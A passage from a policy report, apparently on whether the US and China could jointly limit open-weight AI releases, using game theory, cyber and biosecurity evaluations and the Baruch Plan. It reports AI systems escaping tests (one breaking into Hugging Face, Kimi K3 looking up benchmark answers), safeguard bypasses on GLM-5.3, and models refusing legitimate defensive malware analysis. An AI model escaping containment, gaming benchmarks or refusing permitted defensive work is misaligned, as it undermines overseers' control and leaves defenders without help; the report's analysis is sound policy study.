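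The Chinese government and its AI companies could also disagree about ending open release. Beijing might stop Moonshot from publishing a model that the company wants to release, or the largest companies might close their best models for commercial reasons while Beijing is still praising openness abroad. Alibaba has already gone some way towards closing its best models without any public order from the government.

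### What a change of rank would mean for an arbiter

A limit on publishing frontier weights hurts a follower more than a leader, so support for an international arbiter might come first from whichever country was ahead. Its rival would have good reason to doubt its motives. If Chinese closed models took the lead, Beijing might come to favour limits just as American companies began to defend open release. Their defence might resemble the one in Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), in which Zuckerberg asks Washington to lower barriers to open models so that American companies can compete with China.

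A rule that applied equally to every country could still favour one side. Suppose an arbiter allowed a developer to publish weights only after a closed model of the same general ability had been on the market for six months. Moonshot, a Chinese company, would have had to hold back Kimi K3.1 Pro for about four more months. Amazon, which was 175 days behind when it published Ergo, would have waited about a week.

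A state that expected to change places with its rival might accept such a rule because it would benefit later. But it would have to trust its rival to keep obeying once the rule put the rival at a disadvantage. An agreement with no safeguard against violations would be least stable when the ranking changed, which is also when a dangerous new model would be most likely to appear in an unexpected country. And if a shortage of chips is the main reason for Chinese openness, Beijing would not be much more willing to accept limits once Chinese models caught up.

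Several future events would help to distinguish these explanations:

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company leads the general rankings, sells access to its model and withholds the weights for months | Openness ends at the frontier |
| Chinese companies lead with several models in a row and publish each within weeks | Rank matters little |
| Chinese companies gain many more chips, still trail in quality and stop publishing | A shortage of chips had kept them open |
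| Chinese companies close their models while falling further behind | They need revenue more than users |
| MOFCOM delays or refuses a licence for a model whose developer wants to publish it | The state, not the company, is reversing course |

A single closed model would be weak evidence, particularly if it came from Alibaba, which has held back flagships before. Moonshot's next model would be more informative. The company took 11 days to publish the weights of Kimi K3 and 12 to publish those of K3.1 Pro, so a delay of several months would probably not be routine. Observers would still need to find out whether Moonshot or the ministry had caused the delay.

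## Is open release between rivals a coordination problem?

The answer depends mainly on how dangerous the model is. If a state would gain more from releasing it alone than it would lose from misuse, it has reason to release the model regardless of what its rival does, and trust between the two will not stop it. If it would lose more from misuse than it could gain, it will hold back as long as it expects its rival to do the same, which is a coordination problem and much easier to solve than the first case.

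A small model of two states shows where the line falls. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### Two states, one choice

Suppose that two rival states each have a hazardous model of about the same ability. Each must release the weights or hold them back without knowing what the other will do. Four quantities matter:

- **b** is what a state gains in adoption abroad if it alone releases, after subtracting any revenue or know-how it gives away.
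- **c** is what the other state loses if it holds back and the releaser takes its users.
- **h** is the harm each state suffers from misuse once either model is public. Both suffer it, because criminals anywhere can download the file.
- **e** is the extra harm to each state if the other model becomes public too.

If both release, neither wins users from the other, so b and c drop out.

| | B holds | B releases |
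|---|---|---|
| A holds | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −c − h; B: b − h |
| A releases | A: b − h; B: −c − h | A: −h − e; B: −h − e |

We can find A's best choice by considering each of B's choices in turn. If B holds, A gets b − h by releasing and 0 by holding, so releasing is better if **b > h**. If B releases, A gets −h − e by releasing and −c − h by holding, so releasing is better if **c > e**. The harm h drops out of the second condition because B's weights are already public, so the model's danger does little to deter a rival from following once the other has released.

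### When trust is not enough

Let b = 3, c = 2 and e = 0.5. The table shows what each state gets at two levels of harm.

| Outcome for a state | h = 2 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0 | 0 |
| It alone releases | 1 | −2 |
| It alone holds | −4 | −7 |
| Both release | −2.5 | −5.5 |

With h = 2 this is a prisoner's dilemma. If a state expects its rival to hold, it gets 1 instead of 0 by releasing. If it expects its rival to release, it loses 2.5 instead of 4 by releasing too. So both release and each loses 2.5, though each would have got 0 if both had held. A promise to hold would not change this by itself, since each state would still gain 1 by breaking it while the other kept it.

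A releaser bears only its own share of the harm. If only one side releases, it gains 1 and its rival loses 4.

### When trust is enough

With h = 5, a lone releaser loses 2, so neither state wants to release if the other holds back. But a state that expects its rival to release prefers to release too, because it then loses 5.5 instead of 7. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each hunter stays if he trusts the others to stay, and otherwise leaves to chase a hare.

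Whether a state should hold depends on p, the chance that its rival holds. Holding leaves the state 2 better off if the rival holds and 1.5 worse off if the rival releases, so it is the better choice when 2p > 1.5(1 − p), or when p exceeds 3/7, about 43 per cent. If h were 10, this threshold would fall to 18 per cent, and if h were only 3.5, it would rise to 75 per cent. Agreement is therefore easiest on very dangerous models and may be hardest on moderately dangerous ones, because each side is tempted to release and the damage is still large.

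The political scientist Robert Jervis studied the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), he argued that rivals are more likely to cooperate when they have little to gain by exploiting each other, little to lose by being exploited, much to gain from mutual cooperation and much to lose from mutual hostility, and when each expects the other to cooperate. In the model, these conditions correspond to a small b, a small c, a large h and a large p. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists similar conditions for AI developers: low advantage, low exposure, shared upside, shared downside and high trust.

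Jervis also expected less trouble where states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. That is hard with open weights, because attackers can use the same model to find the same software flaws as the people trying to fix them.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Writers on AI disagree about which game the United States and China are playing, though most of them are describing a race to build powerful AI rather than a choice about releasing it openly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma because each side values its lead over the other more than absolute safety. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) both conclude that it is a stag hunt. The result in *Against racing to AGI* depends on raising the assumed value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

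A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expresses the boundary as a probability. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 per cent. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a compatible result. It finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks of speeding up exceed the advantage of arriving first, which is the same comparison as h against b.

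Rivalry can turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, even when the danger from the model stays the same. Suppose each state counts some fraction of its rival's losses as its own gain. With h = 5, a state that releases alone loses 2 and its rival loses 7, so releasing alone becomes worthwhile once that fraction exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.

This objection applies less strongly to releasing a model than to building one. A state that builds a superior model can keep it for its own army and spies, but publishing the weights gives them to its rival as well, so it can hardly win a lasting military lead that way. It can still win users and influence, which governments may find easier to give up than a military lead.

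### One outsider can be enough

Keeping a dangerous ability out of public hands requires everyone who has it to hold back. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described public goods of this type, where the smallest contribution sets the total and each member in effect has a veto. Theory predicts less free riding on these goods than on others, because nobody can hold back their own contribution and still enjoy the benefit. Experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this. The result is encouraging if open release is a stag hunt, but less so if it is a prisoner's dilemma, where the party that releases also gains by doing so.

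A third country or firm with a comparable model could also release it. Suppose it will do so with probability q if the United States and China both hold, and that each state would then lose h + c. Assume also that its release has no further effect if either state has already released. With h = 5, each state now expects to lose 7q if both hold, while a state that releases alone still loses 2. Releasing is again the better choice once q exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

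Even a smaller risk raises the trust the two states need in each other. At q = 0.1, a state must believe its rival is at least 54 per cent likely to hold, up from 43 per cent. At q = 0.2, the figure is 71 per cent. Small risks from several developers can also add up. If outside developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing, seven of them would be enough to push q past the limit.

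Among outsiders, a developer that is behind is the most likely to release. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) describes a game in which each player cares about its position relative to its best competitor. If all the others keep their models closed, a player gains by opening its own when the outside help it receives is worth more than the boost it gives to that competitor. This favours release by laggards, and nothing in the game restrains them because it does not include misuse.

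Even developers who cared only about the common good could release too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that when several well-meaning agents can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgement, the step will be taken more often than is good, because only the most optimistic agent needs to favour it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner is the bidder with the highest estimate and so may well have overpaid. If five developers each had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would release it would be 67 per cent.

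### Repetition, and a breach everyone can see

The analysis so far assumes that each state chooses once. In practice, a new generation of models arrives every few months, so a state that releases now must consider how its rival will handle the next generation.

In the prisoner's dilemma with h = 2, suppose each state holds until the other releases, after which both release every generation. Let d be the value a state places on the next generation relative to the present one. A state that breaches gains 1 now and loses 2.5 in every later generation, a total loss of 2.5 × d/(1 − d) in present value. Holding is at least as good as breaching if this loss is at least 1, which requires d to be at least about 0.286. A milder response, in which both states release for one generation and then go back to holding, is enough to deter a breach if d is at least 0.4.

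At either figure, the two states need little patience to sustain restraint. But this kind of restraint is only one possible outcome, and two states that began by releasing their models could continue indefinitely. Restraint also depends on later generations of models mattering. If one side thought the coming model would settle the contest, the threat of later consequences would no longer deter it.

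Reciprocity also requires each side to recognise a breach, which Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, lists among the conditions for cooperation between states. An open release is about as visible as a breach can be, and a developer that wants users will normally put its name on it. Detection is less certain in an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), where two countries agree to pause AI development and either might secretly resume. Even there, a 32 per cent chance of detecting cheating in time is enough to deter it.

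Visibility can also shorten the time during which the releaser gains. If gains and harms build up evenly over a six-month generation and the rival responds with a comparable model partway through, the releaser gains at a rate of 1 until the response and loses at a rate of 2.5 afterwards. It ends up worse off if the response comes within the first five-sevenths of the generation, or about 4.3 months.

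The drawback is that nothing can undo the breach. In Gan's game, an alarm lets the other country restart its own programme before it falls behind, but published weights stay public. Retaliation would release a second dangerous model without removing any of the harm from the first. An honest mistake is also hard to forgive, because a state that released a model after a faulty safety test could apologise but could not recall it.

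### When one state has more to gain

The two states have been identical so far, which the United States and China are not. Suppose one is a follower with the same figures as before, and the other is a leader that earns its money from closed models. The leader would gain little from releasing, so let its b be 1. Releasing in response to the follower would also destroy more of its own revenue, so let its e be 3, counting that loss as part of e. With h = 2 the payoffs are:

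| Outcome | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0 | 0 |
| Only the follower releases | 1 | −4 |
| Only the leader releases | −4 | −1 |
| Both release | −2.5 | −5 |

The follower releases its model and the leader withholds its own, regardless of what the other does. This looks much more like the present market than either symmetric game does. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) finds a related pattern among developers, in which a model that scores 10 points higher than the best open one on a 100-point benchmark is 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open.

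The follower now gets 1 from the present outcome and 0 from mutual restraint, so better communication will not persuade it to stop releasing its models openly. Repeating the game also helps less, because the leader could punish a release only by publishing its own model and losing 5 instead of 4, and the follower might not believe that threat. However, the leader could make restraint worthwhile by offering a concession worth more than 1 to the follower in each generation, and would be better off as long as it gave up less than 4.

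If h rises to 5 for both, the problem disappears. The leader still withholds its model whatever the follower does, and the follower, knowing this, would lose 2 by releasing. Neither needs a concession or much trust. So a lopsided market makes agreement harder on moderately dangerous models and easier on very dangerous ones.

### What an arbiter could supply

In the stag hunt, an arbiter mainly needs to assure each state, which already wants to hold, that the other will too. Advance notice of releases, or inspections of how each government licenses them, could raise p above 43 per cent without anyone having the power to forbid a release. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that verification could support cooperation in the race to superintelligence even if it were far from perfect.

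In the prisoner's dilemma, assurance can backfire, because a state that is certain its rival will hold can release and gain 1. A binding veto would not help either if disobeying it carried no penalty. The penalty must exceed 1 to make holding worthwhile when the other side holds, and 1.5 to make it the best choice whatever the other side does. Everyone can see a release, so the penalty would be nearly certain to apply. If a breach were secret and had a one-in-three chance of discovery, the threshold of 1 would rise to 3. Finding someone to impose the penalty is harder. An arbiter with no army or budget could confirm a breach and leave the response to the other state, but repeated play provides roughly the same thing without an arbiter.

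Gan finds that two countries can sustain an agreement only if the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs each country no more than that country gains from cooperating. In the model here, avoiding mutual release is worth 2.5 to each state when h = 2 and 5.5 when h = 5, so monitoring is worthwhile in both games up to those costs.

An arbiter could also pool judgements. In the example with five developers, a majority vote would pass the dangerous model only 6 per cent of the time instead of 67. If each developer also had an 80 per cent chance of recognising a safe model, a majority vote would approve it 94 per cent of the time, whereas a unanimity rule would approve it only 33 per cent of the time. The case for pooling depends on developers making independent errors, and those who rely on the same tests will make the same mistakes. Deference is also not always wise. A critic's essay, *The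 Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their rule.

An agreement between the two states would not hold for long if outsiders could release freely. Both would therefore have an interest in keeping q low, either by bringing other countries into the agreement or by penalizing release by those that stayed out.

### Firms, timing and disputed harm

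The model treats each state as a single player that controls the weights. Abraham and colleagues do the same, assuming that countries guide what their firms do. But a firm may collect most of b while bearing only part of h. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a developer that subtracts only a share of the harm from its profit. With b = 3 and h = 5, a developer that bore less than 60 per cent of its country's harm would release a model that its own government wanted to hold. Each state therefore needs to trust its rival's control over its companies as well as its intentions. The United States has nothing like China's draft licensing rules for open models, so China might still be right to assign a low p to a sincere American promise.

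Developers also have options between releasing a model and withholding it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a developer can give a model to defenders first and publish it later. In that game, early access for defenders works better than either immediate release or secrecy, because defenders gain only while they have something attackers lack. Mozilla used early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Between rival states, early access would lower h for both only if defenders in both countries received it. A head start can also give little protection. In one of Commey's examples, where defenders are slow to act and attackers soon find a substitute, a year's lead has only an 11 per cent chance of protecting anyone before the attackers catch up.

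Mutual release might also have some benefits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between laboratories and finds that they would slow to a jointly agreed pace if all of them published every advance immediately, since none could get ahead. The paper notes that real releases come late and leave much out. Still, the payoffs used here omit both the value of slowing a race and the benefits of open models to their users. They suit an AI model whose harms clearly outweigh such benefits, but would be misleading for most of the models that companies publish.

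*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues more generally that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of relations between states. The unequal case above supports this, since a modest change to one side's payoffs produced a game that was neither.

The largest uncertainty is the value of h. Commey compares four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control is best in 18 per cent of them, but that share ranges from 8 to 32 per cent depending on how widely the assumptions vary. Several quantities that would settle the matter, such as how soon sophisticated attackers could get an equivalent model elsewhere, have not been measured.

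Governments can therefore disagree in good faith about which game they are in. Suppose that releasing a certain model might cause a catastrophe, with a loss of 30 for each state. A government that puts the chance at 20 per cent calculates an expected harm of h = 6 and concludes that it is in a stag hunt. One that puts the chance at 5 per cent calculates h = 1.5 and would release the model. The cautious government may then mistake its rival's release for aggression, even though the rival released the model because it thought it was safe.

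Joint testing could bring the two estimates of h together, but it could not guarantee restraint. If the tests showed that h was above 3, each state would want to hold as long as the other did. If they showed that it was lower, the cautious state would learn that it too could gain from releasing. Sharing information about who is ahead may do more harm than good. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that AI developers in a race take more risks the more they know about one another's capabilities. Two governments that wanted to compare their assessments of danger would therefore have reason to share what a model could help an attacker do, but to withhold how capable it was at everything else.

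## Which dangers would both governments want kept out of public weights?

Two rivals are most likely to agree to withhold a model if its misuse would hurt both of them badly and neither would gain much by publishing it. Models that could aid cyberattacks, help make biological or chemical weapons, or escape human control might all meet these conditions. The evidence of danger is strongest for cyberattacks, but American and Chinese interests probably overlap most on biological weapons.

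### Hacking ability in Chinese open models

Criminals can use an open model against companies and hospitals in either country, and its developer cannot revoke their access. Both governments have responded to the danger of AI hacking, the United States with its June order against Anthropic's models and China with the malicious-code items in its draft export rules. The draft cites the risk to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

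The American and British testing bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, after its launch but before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

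The other test was the same 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used on GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-guarded network would be harder to attack.

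Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the safeguards that the American models have in their public versions. The scores therefore overstate how much more help an ordinary criminal could get from the American models than from Kimi K3.

Chinese models have improved quickly at hacking. CAISI found only a modest gain over an earlier DeepSeek model when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and called GLM-5.2's safeguards and security mixed. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of attack scenarios, according to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* by the AI security company Irregular.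 By October 2026, GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the company's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The safeguards on these models are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI saw similar weakness in DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task and then did it when asked again. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that one attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though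 the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

### Delaying and filtering releases

Some Chinese developers have begun to limit this danger themselves. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Security partners can find many flaws in two weeks, but most software users probably need longer to install the fixes.

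Moonshot tried to make its next model less dangerous. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as training continued. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. It removed both before the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

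Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
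| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal reduced the score gain from the extra training by about a sixth, from 57 points to 47.5. Moonshot still met its stated aim of not using open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", because DeepSeek's open model already scored higher and, by Moonshot's account, so did closed models that had been public for at least three months. But this standard will permit more hacking ability in an open model whenever other developers release stronger models.

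Filtering probably did so little because exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as finding and fixing one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also made by training Kimi K3 further, so the filter could not remove what the older model had already learned. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on security material again. Filtering from the start of training might achieve more, but it might also make the model worse at programming.

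For hacking, filtering cannot yet replace withholding the weights. If the two governments had agreed to keep private any model that solved more than half of these tasks, Moonshot could not have published Kimi K3.1 Pro, even after filtering it.

### Would both states want hacking ability withheld?

Moonshot argues that open models make computer systems safer by letting more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 together with a service that scans code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

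The best example of this benefit comes from Hugging Face. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. The company first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it switched to a Chinese open model, as Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

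This shows that strict refusals can hurt defenders in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. Hugging Face needed a model that would read malicious code, and a closed one might have been enough if its developer had approved Hugging Face for security work. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If Anthropic had published the weights immediately, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws as early as the defenders did.

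But early access helps only the defenders a company selects. The order in June barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, so organisations outside the United States have reason to doubt they would always be included. Beijing could give unpublished Chinese models to its own defenders, but many other countries have no comparable model. A joint limit on open weights would leave those countries more dependent on the two powers. China has promised to share AI with developing countries and might not want to be responsible for that.

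The two states may also judge their exposure differently. Webster thinks cyber risk could lead Beijing to restrict open models, but notes that China already considered itself very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage. The American government has better models of its own, so a Chinese open release adds little to that threat. Criminals could gain more from one, but they would also need expertise, computing power and a motive. Webster is unsure whether any group has all three and lacks only a better open model to attack China. He adds that a disaster traced to a Chinese model could damage China's reputation, as the Covid pandemic did.

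Publishing weights would be a poor choice for a state that wanted to do more damage to its rival than to itself, because it could not control who used them or against whom. Intelligence services that want to hack a rival would do better to keep the strongest models secret, which a limit on publication would let them do. China's draft would forbid exporting malicious-code technology but not using it at home. A limit that allowed private use would be easier for both states to accept, but each would know that the other could still build such tools in secret.

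Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted by Hall, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. His objection is strong against a limit that only one country adopts, but a limit adopted by both would cover the developers of nearly all the strongest models.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Borders would not stop a contagious disease, so neither government could expect to be safe from an outbreak that began in the other's territory. A chemical attack mostly harms people nearby, so the shared interest in preventing one is weaker, though terrorists could strike in either country. Both states belong to the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.

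Neither government has a rule about publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) lists the White House among the institutions that have highlighted AI's biological risks. The clearest Chinese proposal is Huang Li's negative list, which she developed in research supported by a major state grant, according to Cheung and Wang. Taken literally, the part about weaknesses in computer systems would ban almost every strong programming model, including Kimi K3. The part about biological and chemical weapons would affect far fewer products.

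Webster suggests that a demonstration of AI helping to create a dangerous pathogen, even one confined to a laboratory, could persuade Chinese leaders to impose new controls. He doubts they would necessarily ban open releases, because they might consider it enough for developers to remove dangerous information from training data or train models to refuse certain requests.

In the largest laboratory experiment so far, AI helped less than many people had feared. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, all the participants worked alone on five tasks, such as growing cells, that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39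 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody taught them the techniques.

Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

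The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of that time. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on the core tasks, because so few people in either group finished them. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

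The result is also relevant to open models because the companies' safety filters were off, as they would be for someone running downloaded weights. But it is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the general ability of closed models from about a year after the trial. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held the novices back, such as recommending the wrong materials, and people are getting better at using AI models. Trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer, might gain more than novices did. On the other hand, the laboratory supplied materials and equipment that a real attacker would have to obtain.

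Computer-based tests suggest that AI already helps greatly with biology work that needs no laboratory. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every AI agent they tested outperformed the median human expert on three biology tasks that also required software skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times more accurate on digital tasks than novices with only the internet. The gap between these results and the trial's suggests that manual skill is still an obstacle, though better AI advice might help people acquire it faster.

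Developers have started to use Chinese open models as a baseline for judging the risks of their own. The company Reflection tested whether an early version of its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The test covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work. Now that Kimi K3 is public, a similar model can more easily pass a test of marginal risk, which measures only the risk a model adds to what is already available. Each government therefore has an interest in what the other country's developers publish first.

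### AI that escapes control

Several AI systems escaped from tests in 2026, including the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 left its test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) treats the break-in as more important news than that week's argument between Washington and Beijing about whose models other countries should use.

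An AI system that nobody controls could do damage anywhere, including in the country that built it. In July, President Xi asked for better measures against loss of control, and the White House Accord has American companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities. Scientists from both countries have proposed red lines on loss of control. Webster cites Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks a major incident could lead China to stop publishing its most advanced models.

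Yet a limit on publication would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had not published the model. Publishing weights does make an escape harder to deal with, since no company can switch off every copy. But the danger begins during training and testing, so the two governments would need rules about how developers contain their models as well as about release.

Deciding which weights are too dangerous would also be hard. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face quoted by Hall, argues that safety increasingly depends on the system around a model, including what an AI agent has permission to do and whether it runs in isolation. Weights that are harmless in a chatbot could be dangerous in an agent with access to a company's computers.

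### The likeliest first limit

A first joint limit would most likely cover models that could substantially help someone make a contagious biological weapon. Such a weapon could kill people in both countries, and neither state would gain much influence by publishing instructions for one. Open release also helps defenders less here than in cybersecurity, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing software.

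The limit should also do less harm to developers' business than a limit on hacking would, because few customers need help with dangerous pathogens, while almost every business customer wants a model that can program. A developer might be able to remove the most dangerous biological material and release the model with its other abilities nearly intact. Moonshot's experience shows that filtering can work less well than hoped, so someone would still have to test the filtered model before release.

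The main reason to doubt this prediction is that both governments have acted first on hacking. The June order and China's proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology both respond to abilities that AI models already have, while the trial by Hong and colleagues gives sceptics a reason to wait before acting on biology. A serious cyberattack that harmed both countries could move hacking ahead of biology. Even then, the two governments would have to decide how much hacking ability is too much in a model that programmers use every day.

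Detailed results from tests for biological danger could show a rival or a thief how to make a weapon. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on which kinds of help to test for, each testing its own country's models, and sharing only whether each model passed.

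## What do nonproliferation regimes show about rivals restricting a technology together?

Rival powers have agreed several times to restrict dangerous technologies. Usually they limited what other countries could obtain, or wrote common rules that each government applied to itself. They have not let an international body forbid them something they badly wanted. The United States proposed such a body for atomic energy in 1946, and that proposal is the closest precedent for an international arbiter over AI models.

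### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, recommended an international authority with a world monopoly on most major nuclear work. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the authority would have relied more on owning the dangerous plants than on inspecting national ones.

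The American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, took this plan to the United Nations on 14 June and added penalties. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed that the authority own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Ownership would make cheating easier to spot, since any dangerous plant the authority did not run would be a violation. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto a violator's punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the controls were working.

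Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban the weapons and then discuss how to enforce the ban, and the veto would remain. Under the American timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the United States still had the bomb. Without a veto, it could also have faced punishment by a UN majority that leaned towards Washington.

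Inspection was another obstacle. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called inspection the basic issue and thought that Gromyko's proposal obscured it. The Soviet Union did soften its formal position. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies, though within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

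The UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

The plan would probably have failed even if it had been better drafted. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. But the American terms made the plan easy to refuse. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

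Beijing could say the same of a ban on publishing frontier weights if the country with the best closed models proposed it. Such a ban would be much less restrictive than Baruch's proposal, however, because China could keep building and using any model it liked.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

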